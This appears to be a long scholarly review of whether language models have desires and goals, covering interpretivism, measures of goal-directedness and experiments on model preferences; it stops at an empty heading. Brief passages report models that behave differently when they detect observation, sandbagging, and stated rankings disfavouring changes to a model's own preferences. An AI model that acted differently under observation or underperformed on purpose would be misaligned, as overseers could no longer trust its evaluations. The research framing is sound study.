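In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers suggests a way to discuss what models want without settling whether they really want anything. A system has a "quasi-desire" for something if its behavior can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as desiring it. An interpretivist would say that such a system has a desire. Chalmers uses the same definition but leaves open whether quasi-desires are desires, or even mental states. When a model helps you with a puzzle, you can say that it quasi-desires to solve it without settling whether it is conscious.

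Chalmers admits that a system can easily qualify as having quasi-desires. A Roomba robot vacuum that maps an apartment has a quasi-desire to cover the floor. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term is therefore not much help. By the same standard, the simple 1960s chatbot ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about the people who typed to it, yet ELIZA seems very different from a modern language model. Congdon thinks we'll eventually have to decide whether models have real desires.

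The prefix "quasi-" also leaves out which marks of desire are missing. It indicates only that a state may not be a real desire. Someone who saw only the models' choices in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment would probably ascribe quasi-desires for the chosen outcomes, but might not if they also knew that the models wrote no better when those outcomes were at stake. Even if we never settle whether a quasi-desire is a real desire, we need to know what behavior the interpretation was based on before we can use it to predict anything.

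Attributing desires too easily is a bigger problem for interpretivists, because they are talking about real desires. A chess program that wins however you play wants checkmate in the sense that Soares calls behaviorist in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. An interpretivist may have to say that it wants checkmate, without that qualification. Dennett accepted such consequences, "gladly paying the price of a few recalcitrant intuitions" for a more general theory. Jerry Fodor and other realists hold that a system could behave just as if it had desires but have none, because it lacked the right internal representations.

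Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, looks for a position between them. He distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on particular mechanisms, from "shallow" ones, which don't. Mental imagery is fairly deep. People who report no mental images can still judge whether two objects are the same shape seen from different angles, and we say they do it without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. Shevlin thinks nausea is also deep, but that belief and desire are shallow. If we met aliens with cities and art but no feelings like ours, we could hardly make sense of them without supposing they believed and wanted things.

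Shevlin allows that human beliefs and desires may form a natural kind that excludes machines, but there could also be a broader kind that includes both people and machines. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different sorts of cells, whose electrical responses to light are opposite. A biologist who studies only vertebrate vision will treat one sort of cell as essential, while one who studies vision in all animals will need a more abstract account. To keep chess programs out of the broader kind, Shevlin points out that their "beliefs" are only about chess, whereas a language model's cover almost every subject and can combine to produce new ideas.

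That is a good reason to distinguish the beliefs of a language model from those of a chess program. It is less clear that the same reason applies to desires, because a system could know about almost everything and want very little. The relevant breadth for desire is the range of means a system will use to reach the same outcome, and the range of circumstances in which it will do so. A Roomba has little of this breadth. It will steer around a chair, but it won't ask you to move the chair, and it won't order a new battery when its own is failing.

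Shevlin would also give up the idea that a state either is a belief or isn't. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't ask who did it or why. Andy Egan has suggested that such a state is halfway between belief and imagination, and he and Tyler Doggett have argued for a similar category near desire. If mental states vary along several dimensions, we could describe a model's state by how closely it resembles a human desire on each one. This would be more informative than the prefix "quasi", though we would have to measure each dimension separately.

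### Unstable behavior

Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a small change to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. This makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein think this sensitivity may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, but they offer two possible replies.

One view is that each session with a model produces a different agent. If you ask a model for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, then on this view Tuesday's agent has no interest in poetry but does want to beat you. This lets us keep attributing desires, but only within a single session. It also removes the reason to expect what we learn about one session to hold for the next, and being able to generalize in that way is most of what we would want from a natural kind.

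The other reply is that a model has some stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. Its answers vary because users want different things, and when they contradict one another, the model may not believe everything it says. Such a goal would support predictions across conversations. But almost any answer can be interpreted as an attempt to please somebody, so anyone who proposes this goal should say in advance how the model would behave differently without it. For example, a model that wants to please should flatter a user even when its instructions tell it to be blunt.

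Congdon thinks instability also counts against quasi-desires. He grants that Claude models seem to have a few lasting preferences, such as their support for animal welfare. But telling a model to act as a villain can immediately reverse its apparent beliefs, and he doubts that something a single prompt can reverse is a psychological state. Chalmers answers this sort of objection by saying that an interpreter needs only a core of consistency, and that models can lack quasi-desires in areas where they have no such core. This seems right but incomplete. People also behave very differently at a funeral and at a party, but we can usually trace both behaviors to the same lasting desires. Experiments are needed to show whether a model's consistent core is large enough for us to do the same.

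### Model, character or conversation

The villain also raises the question of who has the desire. It could be the model, which can play the villain or the helpful assistant, or it could be the character. Chalmers thinks that what we talk to is neither the abstract model nor the hardware, but a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. His argument, as Congdon reports it, works by elimination:

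1. The model itself is a set of numbers, which do nothing until a machine runs them.
2. No one machine will do, since a conversation can move from one to another without the user noticing.
3. A company can even switch models partway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
4. What connects the steps is that each machine receives the history of the conversation from the one before.

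The philosopher Jonathan Birch draws a different conclusion from similar facts. If data centers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas handle successive steps of your conversation, he thinks the lasting companion you seem to be talking to is an illusion. The machines pass along a transcript, but he thinks one mind needs more than that to persist. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* gives Chalmers's reply that an Amazon shopping cart also runs on machines around the world, and we don't conclude that there is no cart. This shows that a virtual thing can last, but a shopping cart doesn't need a mind, so the example may not extend to minds.

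Keeling and Street disagree with Birch about where the character is. They think it emerges from the conversation, as the user and the model each try to predict the other, rather than existing inside any model. They argue that if interpretivism is true, these characters plausibly have minds, but they don't argue that interpretivism is true. Their reason is that supposing the character has beliefs and desires is the only efficient way to predict how the conversation will go, which is enough for an interpretivist to conclude that it has them.

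But they also describe a case in which predictive usefulness isn't enough. Two friends are playing Dungeons and Dragons, and one plays a bard who wants to follow a queen wherever she goes. The bard's desire helps you predict the game. Yet the bard has no mind, because you can explain the game more simply by supposing there are two players who want to keep up a pretense than four people with minds of their own.

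The same could be true of a chatbot, with the model as the player and the assistant as the bard. Keeling and Street reject this interpretation, but whether it is right seems to depend on what the model is like. If the model has a stable desire to please the user, that desire explains what the character does, and there is no need to attribute separate desires to the character. If the model has no desires of its own, the character is a better candidate for having them.

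Shanahan and his colleagues recommend thinking of chatbots as role-playing, so that we can use words like "want" without taking them literally. This works well for some of the odd things chatbots say. When a Claude model ran a vending business for Anthropic, it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The model had no way to do this, so an interpretivist needn't believe that it intended to. But Shevlin asks who is playing the role. We understand an angry character on stage because a real actor intends to portray anger. Shanahan and his colleagues recognize this difficulty, and Shevlin notes that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also discuss it in interpretivist work on what models want.

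One answer is that nobody is playing the character, and that the text can make sense without anyone having planned it. This happens in the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, where each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. Shevlin thinks this answer fits models trained only to predict text, since they drift between voices. He finds it much less convincing for today's assistants, which keep a consistent personality while they search the web and work with other agents.

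The choice between these candidates affects when we should expect a desire to persist. A desire that belongs to the model should appear whichever character it plays. One that belongs to the character should change when a developer rewrites the character's description, and might survive a switch to another model. One that belongs to the conversation should end with it. The choice also affects what experiments on preferences measure. Researchers who start a thousand new conversations and ask for a choice in each may be questioning one subject a thousand times or a thousand subjects once each. If the answers agree, the obvious explanation is that all the conversations share a model.

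### Testing across contexts

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers who look for beliefs and desires inside models often start in the wrong place. The usual method is to list what a belief or desire does, then look for an internal state that does those things. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide what the lawyer says, so using a probe to find a state that roughly fits the description may not be enough to distinguish belief from acceptance. You would also have to check whether the lawyer says the same thing in private.

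Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have desires because they have enough of the features of desire listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Friedman and Duede reply that to check such a claim, we will probably need to see how a model behaves when circumstances change, for example when it can choose what information to look at or when its own survival is at stake. Complete access to the model's internal activity might be neither necessary nor sufficient for checking the claim.

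They suggest varying four things:

- the model's training and standing instructions
- the wording and purpose of the prompt
- the tools it can use
- how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

Suppose an agent seems to want its code to pass a set of tests. If it keeps trying to pass them with different tools, under differently worded instructions and after losing track of the original plan, we have good reason to ascribe a lasting disposition to it. If it stops trying when someone rephrases the request, we probably described the desire too broadly.

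Friedman and Duede take their model from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find their way in the dark, and researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. The researchers didn't realize until they watched the fish hunt that these signals were mostly communication from other fish, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. They had learned from the fish's behavior what to look for inside the fish, so the example also supports looking inside.

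There is a further reason to do both with language models. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models often give misleading reports of what they are doing, and that some may behave differently when they detect that someone is watching. A model that pursued one outcome when observed and another when unobserved could pass a long series of behavioral tests. An interpretivist can say that the tests didn't cover some of the behavior that matters. But if the model can always tell when it is being tested, more tests of the same kind won't help, and researchers will need evidence from its internal states even if desire is just a pattern in behavior.

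## Goal-directedness and attempts to measure it

Goals seem easier to study than desires. A goal doesn't have to involve pleasure or attention, and for decades engineers have been building machines that seem to have goals. If goal-directedness is a single property, researchers could study it in AI systems without first settling what desire is.

### A missile, a falcon, a thermostat and a flower

A heat-seeking missile and a falcon both chase a target and change course when it moves. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes two features that many twentieth-century philosophers thought such systems share. One is plasticity, the ability to reach an outcome from different starting points or by different routes. The other is persistence, the ability to compensate for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A thermostat has both to a modest degree, since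 it will warm a cool room or a freezing one and turn the heating back on if you open a window.

Evolution can also give an organism a useful response without this sort of persistence. The scarlet gilia, a flowering plant, changes the color of its flowers at the height of summer. Something inside it must track the season and trigger the change, and natural selection presumably favored the change because it brought some benefit. But if the color change fails to bring that benefit, the plant may have no other way to get it.

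Even a persistent evolved behavior may aim at something other than what evolution selected it for. Some plankton move up and down in the water each day, and experiments with artificial light suggest that their goal is to keep the brightness around them constant. But Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the behavior probably evolved because of something that goes along with brightness, such as the risk from predators. Similarly, an AI system could come to pursue something other than what its developers reward.

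It is harder to say which of these systems represent the outcome to themselves. Okasha describes one way a system can pursue a goal, which is to have an inner state that represents the goal, compare this with how things are, and act to reduce the difference. Taken literally, this is what a thermostat does with the temperature you set. Tugby finds it hard to see how such simple systems could really have representations, and Ward (2026) points out that philosophers have said little about when a state that directs behavior counts as a representation.

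A simpler process is easy to mistake for planning. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach prey, losing sight of it for part of the way, and they seem to study the terrain before they set off. Experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, which determines where they turn at each moment. A falcon may plan some of its hunts, but watching it fly around obstacles wouldn't show whether it does.

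### What the biological cases share

Okasha asks whether goal-directedness is a natural kind, and he thinks earlier writers took for granted that it is. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process follows an evolved program that encodes its endpoint. But the genome isn't a fixed set of instructions, because the environment often affects which genes are active. The philosopher Ernest Nagel relied on plasticity and persistence instead. For example, the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. This approach made it difficult to explain why a marble doesn't have the bottom of a bowl as its goal, even though it rolls there from wherever you drop it.

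Nagel's approach also has trouble with goals that aren't reached. A cat crouches at a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. We could say that the cat's goal is to catch a mouse because the cat would have chased one if one had appeared. But it would also have gone after a bowl of cream. And if its owner had turned up with salmon just as a mouse came out, the cat might have ignored the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that explains what the cat would do, and so can't be defined by listing what it would do.

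Okasha's more basic worry is that goal-directed processes are too different from one another to form a natural kind. A tadpole becomes a frog, an injured salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Each process reliably reaches an endpoint, but you learn nothing about the others by learning how one works. People are also inclined from an early age to see purposes where there are none, so these processes may have nothing in common except that they look purposeful to us. Okasha concludes that they form a natural kind only if they share something internal. He thinks the best candidate is a representation of the goal that helps to bring that goal about, but whether a tadpole's genes represent a frog is controversial.

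In this broad sense, goal-directedness is less unified than desire is in mammals. "Wanting", "liking" and learned value have different mechanisms, but they affect one another and respond to the same bodily needs. A thermostat and a salamander's leg are both goal-directed in the broad sense, but they have no similar connection. If you know that a system is goal-directed in this sense, you can predict where it will end up, but not much else.

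Psychologists usually use "goal-directed" more narrowly. An insect that flies toward light is goal-directed by Mayr's standard, but not by that of the devaluation test, which requires an animal to act on what it knows about an outcome and how much it currently values that outcome. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests that the hallmark of goal-directed behavior is being guided by goals combined with knowledge of the world. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon without getting hurt will go on practice runs, but will lengthen them gradually. This sort of goal-directedness supports more predictions because the runner, unlike a missile, can use news such as the race moving to another month, and you can work out what the runner will do in response.

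Some theorists look for unity in self-maintenance instead. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), the most basic goal of a living thing is to keep itself going, and this goal comes from its own organization, whereas a machine gets its goal from a designer. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also ground goals in self-maintenance rather than in a history of selection. On this approach, a bacterium has goals of its own and a missile doesn't. Today's language models probably don't either, since people keep them running. The difference is real, but it may not matter for predicting behavior, since a missile pursues its target persistently even though reaching it destroys the missile.

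### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea that we should ascribe goals when they help us predict behavior into a calculation. You can describe a system as a device, by listing how it responds to each input, or as an agent, by saying what it is trying to achieve and working out what it should do to achieve it. The device description is better for a thrown stone, because physics explains its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the device description is an enormous list of numbers, while the agent description is just "it wants to win at Go." That network can play well without searching ahead, so a system can count as an agent on this approach even if it doesn't plan.

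Orseau and colleagues tried this out on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device models predicted each move from the previous one and from what was in front of the triangle. The agent models assumed that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. Each set of models gave a probability to the whole path. If you start with even odds, Bayes' rule then gives:

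Probability of an agent = probability of the path if agent ÷ (probability of the path if agent + probability of the path if device)

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent models as under the device models, so the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9%. When it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, its path was much more probable under the device models. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

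The result can depend on which models you include. On one path the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned around and went to the green one. The method rated the triangle almost certainly an agent, but would have favored a device if it had not included models that let the goal change partway. A triangle that moved at random was rated a device with 92% probability, although neither set of models predicted its path well. The method only compares the two sets, so a high probability for one may only mean that the other predicted even worse. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer and call the probability subjective.

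### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a supposed goal with chance instead of with a device. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese to its left or right, each equally often. The score takes four steps to compute:

1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. For every level of success the mouse could have, make a model that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible.
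3. Pick the model that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Subtract how well you would have predicted it by treating all its options as equally likely.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 90% of the time, whichever side it is on. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.9 and the other move 0.1. The measure of how well a model predicts is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, so:

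Score = (0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, one that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. A mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable, but it also scores 0 for this goal because it gets the cheese only half the time. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that heads for it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

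The score depends on how you describe the actions. If you count walking away from the cheese and running away from it as two actions, but every way of approaching it as one, the best model assigns a probability of 0.9 to approaching and 0.05 to each way of leaving, and chance is now one in three. The score rises from 0.37 to 0.70, although the mouse behaves exactly as before. Dividing by the highest possible score doesn't fix this, because the result still rises from 53% to 64%.

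Measured goal-directedness also depends on which goals you consider. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that a simulated system had to reach from one square to four. The score for reaching the area fell, because the system was more likely to get there by luck. But when they searched over many possible goals, the score stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest of the squares and so looked as if it wanted those squares in particular.

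If you allow any goal, the score means very little, because a system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very informative to score a language model on the text it writes. You would instead have to pick outcomes the text might bring about, and if you missed the one the model was pursuing, its score could be misleadingly low. They therefore treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness, not as goal-directedness itself.

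The score often doesn't distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it must score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one, provided you allow any ranking of the possibilities. If money is the only way to get a house, someone saving for a house will score at least as high for money as for the house. A miser would also look directed toward money, so the score alone can't show whether a desire for money is intrinsic.

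### Whether anyone can measure it objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They make this argument about both measures of behavior and methods that look for goals inside a system.

Goals are vague. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we could keep adding details forever. But experiments can rule out many of the possibilities. Researchers could swap the cheese for another kind, or let the mouse eat its fill of something else first, much as psychologists did with rats and food pellets. Some possibilities will always remain, but that is true of any theory that goes beyond the data.

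Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Nothing it does can bring it closer to cheese, so it scores 0 however much it wants cheese. They are right, but this is a reason to test the mouse in a different maze. With two mice in the maze, the right move for each may depend on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese could be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable. But a goal could be hard to calculate and still be there, and they say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. An experimenter could also make the second mouse follow a fixed rule and treat it as part of the maze, though the result would then hold only for that kind of opponent.

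On looking inside a system for its goals, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the same goal can take many different physical forms. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. But a network's weights determine how it classifies every example, so you could find out which task it had learned by running it. The weights therefore contained the information, and the program failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the program's limitations might be to blame. It's also doubtful that a network that only classifies examples has a goal.

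The best reply to their overall conclusion is that a measurement can be relative without being a matter of opinion. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency has to be made relative to a frame of reference. Speed is also relative, since a passenger walking down the aisle of a moving train is slow relative to the train and fast relative to the ground, but neither measurement is subjective. Similarly, two people who agree on the possible goals, the actions and the situations will both calculate 0.37 for the mouse.

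Some frames predict more than others, which counts against a reply Rajcic and Søgaard could make, that nothing about the mouse tells us which frame to use. If the cheese has always been on the right, "it wants the cheese" and "it wants to reach the right-hand wall" fit equally well. Once you move the cheese to the left, only one of them will still predict the mouse's behavior, whichever the observer prefers. Such tests won't always rule out all but one frame, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that researchers should state their assumptions. They are also open to the measures being useful tools. They propose putting AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watching for features such as persistence. That would be valuable, but nobody can record persistence without first saying which outcome the system persists in pursuing.

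### Degrees and interventions

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, places goal-directedness on a continuum that runs from simple physical systems through living things to language models and robots. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) also treats goals as a matter of degree. The ICLR paper proposes intervening on a system to test whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores and stabilizes information about one.

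What an intervention shows depends on what you change. *Discovering Agents* suggests changing the effects of a system's actions. A rock that happens to be the right size to slow the flow of water through a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe got wider, but an agent would adapt. A thermostat copes well with an open window, but if you rewire it so that its signal for heat turns on the air conditioning, it will make a cold room colder and never correct the mistake. A rat, by contrast, can learn that a lever now does something different.

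A single continuum may therefore be too simple. A missile never stops pursuing its target, whereas people often lose interest in a goal when their first attempt fails. But people can also find a completely new way to get what they want, which a missile can't do. It would be more useful to report a system's persistence and the range of its methods separately than to combine them on one scale.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square through mazes written out as text. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't just relying on familiar layouts. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

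But the model also tended to move toward keys that did nothing. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward the useless key. Other mazes had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key. The model may have had a weak second goal of collecting keys, or it may have mistakenly expected to need the key later. Telling the model that the key is useless could help separate these explanations. If it still picked up keys, a mistake about their use would be a less likely explanation.

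### Goals that come from learning

The tests so far cover only what a system does now. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) argues that having goals also depends on how the system came to do it. Butlin builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a system acts only if it has *learned* to respond to something in its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good meets this condition, but a thermostat and a scarlet gilia don't.

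Butlin thinks Dretske's condition is still too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels pictures, learned to answer "panda" when shown a panda, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its training used supervised learning, in which the training process supplies the correct answer to each input and the system's answers don't affect which input comes next. AlexNet therefore had no opportunity to learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

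In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs change the situation it faces next, and it has to learn which early steps lead to later rewards. Suppose a program gets 10 points for opening a door and none for picking up the key it needs. Both actions start with a value of 0. When the program first opens the door, it moves the value of that action halfway to 10, to 5. The next time it picks up the key, it can take an action valued at 5. It discounts this to 4.5 because of the delay and moves the value of picking up the key halfway there, to 2.25. The program is now more likely to pick up the key *because* of what the key leads to.

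Butlin holds that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce some of its outputs because they help it do well later on. In a second paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons. Fixed weights are a problem for the reward theory of desire but not for Butlin's view, on which a system that can no longer learn is still an agent because past learning of the right kind explains what it does.

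His view also implies that two systems could behave identically although only one was an agent. You could record what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. Butlin says that the copy isn't an agent, because its training was never sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. This makes sense if a goal is a standard of success that a system gets from its history, as a heart gets the function of pumping blood from natural selection. But if the copy responds to every situation as the original does, the difference in their histories won't help predict what either will do.

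Language models are usually trained first to predict the next word and then with reinforcement learning. Butlin argues that a model with only the first kind of training isn't an agent, since nothing it outputs during training affects its next input. On his view, whether reinforcement learning then creates goals can depend on what counts as one output. Suppose people rate a model's reply to a single question. If each word is an output, the early words become part of the input for later ones, and training favors early words that lead to a good reply. If the whole reply is one output, nothing comes after it, and the model is more like a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin says such programs generally aren't agents.

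This problem mostly disappears when developers train a model on long tasks with tools. A model that runs a test, reads the error message and edits its code changes what it will see next, however you divide up its outputs. If developers reward it only when the software works, it can learn to run tests because of what they lead to. By Butlin's standard, it is an agent to the extent that this learning explains what it does. The same model could therefore be an agent when it fixes bugs but hardly one when it continues a poem in a way it learned purely from prediction.

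Now suppose that a developer trains a smaller model to copy this one's successful transcripts. On Butlin's view, the smaller model has no goals of its own, however well it writes software. You could test whether this matters in practice by giving both models a broken tool that wasn't in either model's training. If only the first model finds a way around it, the history of rewards would help predict which models will persist. If both do, we should expect the copy to persist too, whether or not we call it an agent.

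## Whether language models' preferences drive their behaviour

Researchers have to propose a goal before they can score a system for goal-directedness. With a language model, they can find a candidate by asking which of two outcomes it prefers. Economists call the answer a stated preference and distinguish it from a revealed preference, which they infer from choices that have consequences. The two often differ in people, and it's unclear how well either predicts what a model will do.

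### From choices to a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between two at a time. They repeated most questions ten times and showed each pair in both orders.

To turn the answers into a ranking, they assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, in a bell curve with its own mean and variance. Then:

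Probability of choosing x over y = Φ[(mean of x − mean of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y)]

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose that less poverty has a mean of 1.5, a kayak 0.5 and a horse −0.5, and that every variance is 0.5. The model should then choose less poverty over the kayak 84% of the time, and the kayak over the horse equally often. A researcher can check the further prediction that it should choose less poverty over the horse 98% of the time. If the model usually chose the horse over less poverty instead, its preferences would be circular, and no set of means would predict all three results.

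The largest models had circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The larger models also tended to value a gamble at about the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. GPT-4o's ranking hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors to them or placed them after long software logs.

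Some of the rankings were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly.

But a ranking can be coherent without having anything to do with desire. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked models to alphabetize a list of organizations to check that they could follow instructions, and the models did so almost perfectly. If you asked a model which of two names comes first in the alphabet, and did this for enough pairs, you could fit utilities to its answers and predict the rest, but this would not show that the model wants things that come earlier in the alphabet.

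Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions instead of forced choices, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched their top-ranked option a little over 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to open questions, but the answers are still only statements about what the model would choose. They also found that larger models gave low rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. These rankings are stated preferences too and, as they point out, don't show that today's models resist having their preferences changed.

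### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman set up a writing competition to test whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects how well it works. Each model did the same task once for an outcome it ranked high and once for one it ranked low. The tasks included essays, grant abstracts, translations from Chinese, and reports on technical failures. The promised outcomes were political policies and lives saved (people of various religions or nationalities, or animals of various species).

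Three other models judged each of the 8,400 pairs of texts. They could declare a tie, and did so for more than half of the pairs, which left 3,865 decided. Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks and judging method to compare several other prompts:

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of decided pairs won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
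| Outcome the model ranked high | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Direct appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-ranked outcomes gave no reliable advantage over low-ranked ones in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while direct appeals worked in 25.

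The appeals make the null result easier to interpret because they produced texts that the same judges preferred, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference. Models also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, even after outright refusals were removed, which suggests that they don't simply ignore what a prompt says about a sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse writing may be a weaker form of refusal and not a sign of what the models want.

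The responses to these appeals don't show that anything motivated the models, however, because an appeal for effort also indicates what sort of text to produce. Reports on technical failures grew by about 66 words, for example, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports. A model could write more just by following instructions. The prompts also instructed the models to focus solely on the topic, and a model following that instruction might have disregarded the sponsor.

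The experiment doesn't rule out a small effect. If the true figure were 53.6%, the top of the interval, the high-ranked outcome would produce the better text in about 25 of every 100 pairs and the worse text in about 21, and the rest would be ties. Wider gaps between the two utilities didn't reliably raise the win rate. The tenth of pairs with the widest gaps had the highest rate, 57.3%, but the rates for the other tenths showed no clear pattern. The experiment would be worth repeating with only the most extreme outcomes.

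One might also object that most of the low-ranked outcomes were good, and someone who would rather save 60 people than one may still do their best to save one. This objection applies less to the policies, because the models' lowest-ranked ones included a total ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. Even for policies, a bigger gap in utility made no reliable difference to the models' behaviour.

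Letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't change the result. The models also solved 57.7% of programming problems for a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% for none. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, because of the cost. This gap is important because Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent as models get larger. Larger models' preferences might also be more motivating.

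### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested five frontier models from two unnamed companies. They measured each model's preferences among 72 organizations, then looked for effects of those preferences in separate conversations.

The clearest effect was on advice. When a user asked which of two organizations to give money to, all five models tended to recommend the one they preferred. Rankings by preference and by recommendation had a correlation of .94 to .98, where 1 would be a perfect match. But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are so similar that a model could answer both from the same general impression of an organization, without caring whether it gets the money.

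Refusals are more interesting, because declining to answer is a different kind of behavior from choosing. All five models refused to give donation advice more often when it involved organizations they ranked low, with correlations from .57 to .83. Reluctance to help those organizations would explain this, but so would controversy around some of them, which might lead a model both to rank them low and to avoid recommending them.

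Next, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, supposedly to help a user win prize money for one of the organizations. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the organization, two showed no significant relationship between preference and accuracy, and one tended to be slightly less accurate for the organizations it preferred. The effects were tiny. In the model with the strongest relationship, which Slama and colleagues call Model C, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred organization to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

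On harder tasks, in which the models used tools to research questions or solve hacking challenges, Slama and colleagues found no sign that preferences mattered. But they could test only ten organizations per model on these tasks, and they warn that they may have missed a small effect.

The models differed in ways that the averages don't show. Model C's preferences predicted its advice, its accuracy and its refusals, both when users asked for advice and when they asked for help with the questions. Model D also gave advice in line with its preferences, but it refused to answer the questions more often when it preferred the organization. If several effects of a preference occur together in one model but not in another, the answer may differ between language models.

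Slama and colleagues were interested in these effects because of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. They didn't measure sandbagging directly, and they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so their results are weak evidence about what a model would do if it had time to plan.

### Evidence for a closer link

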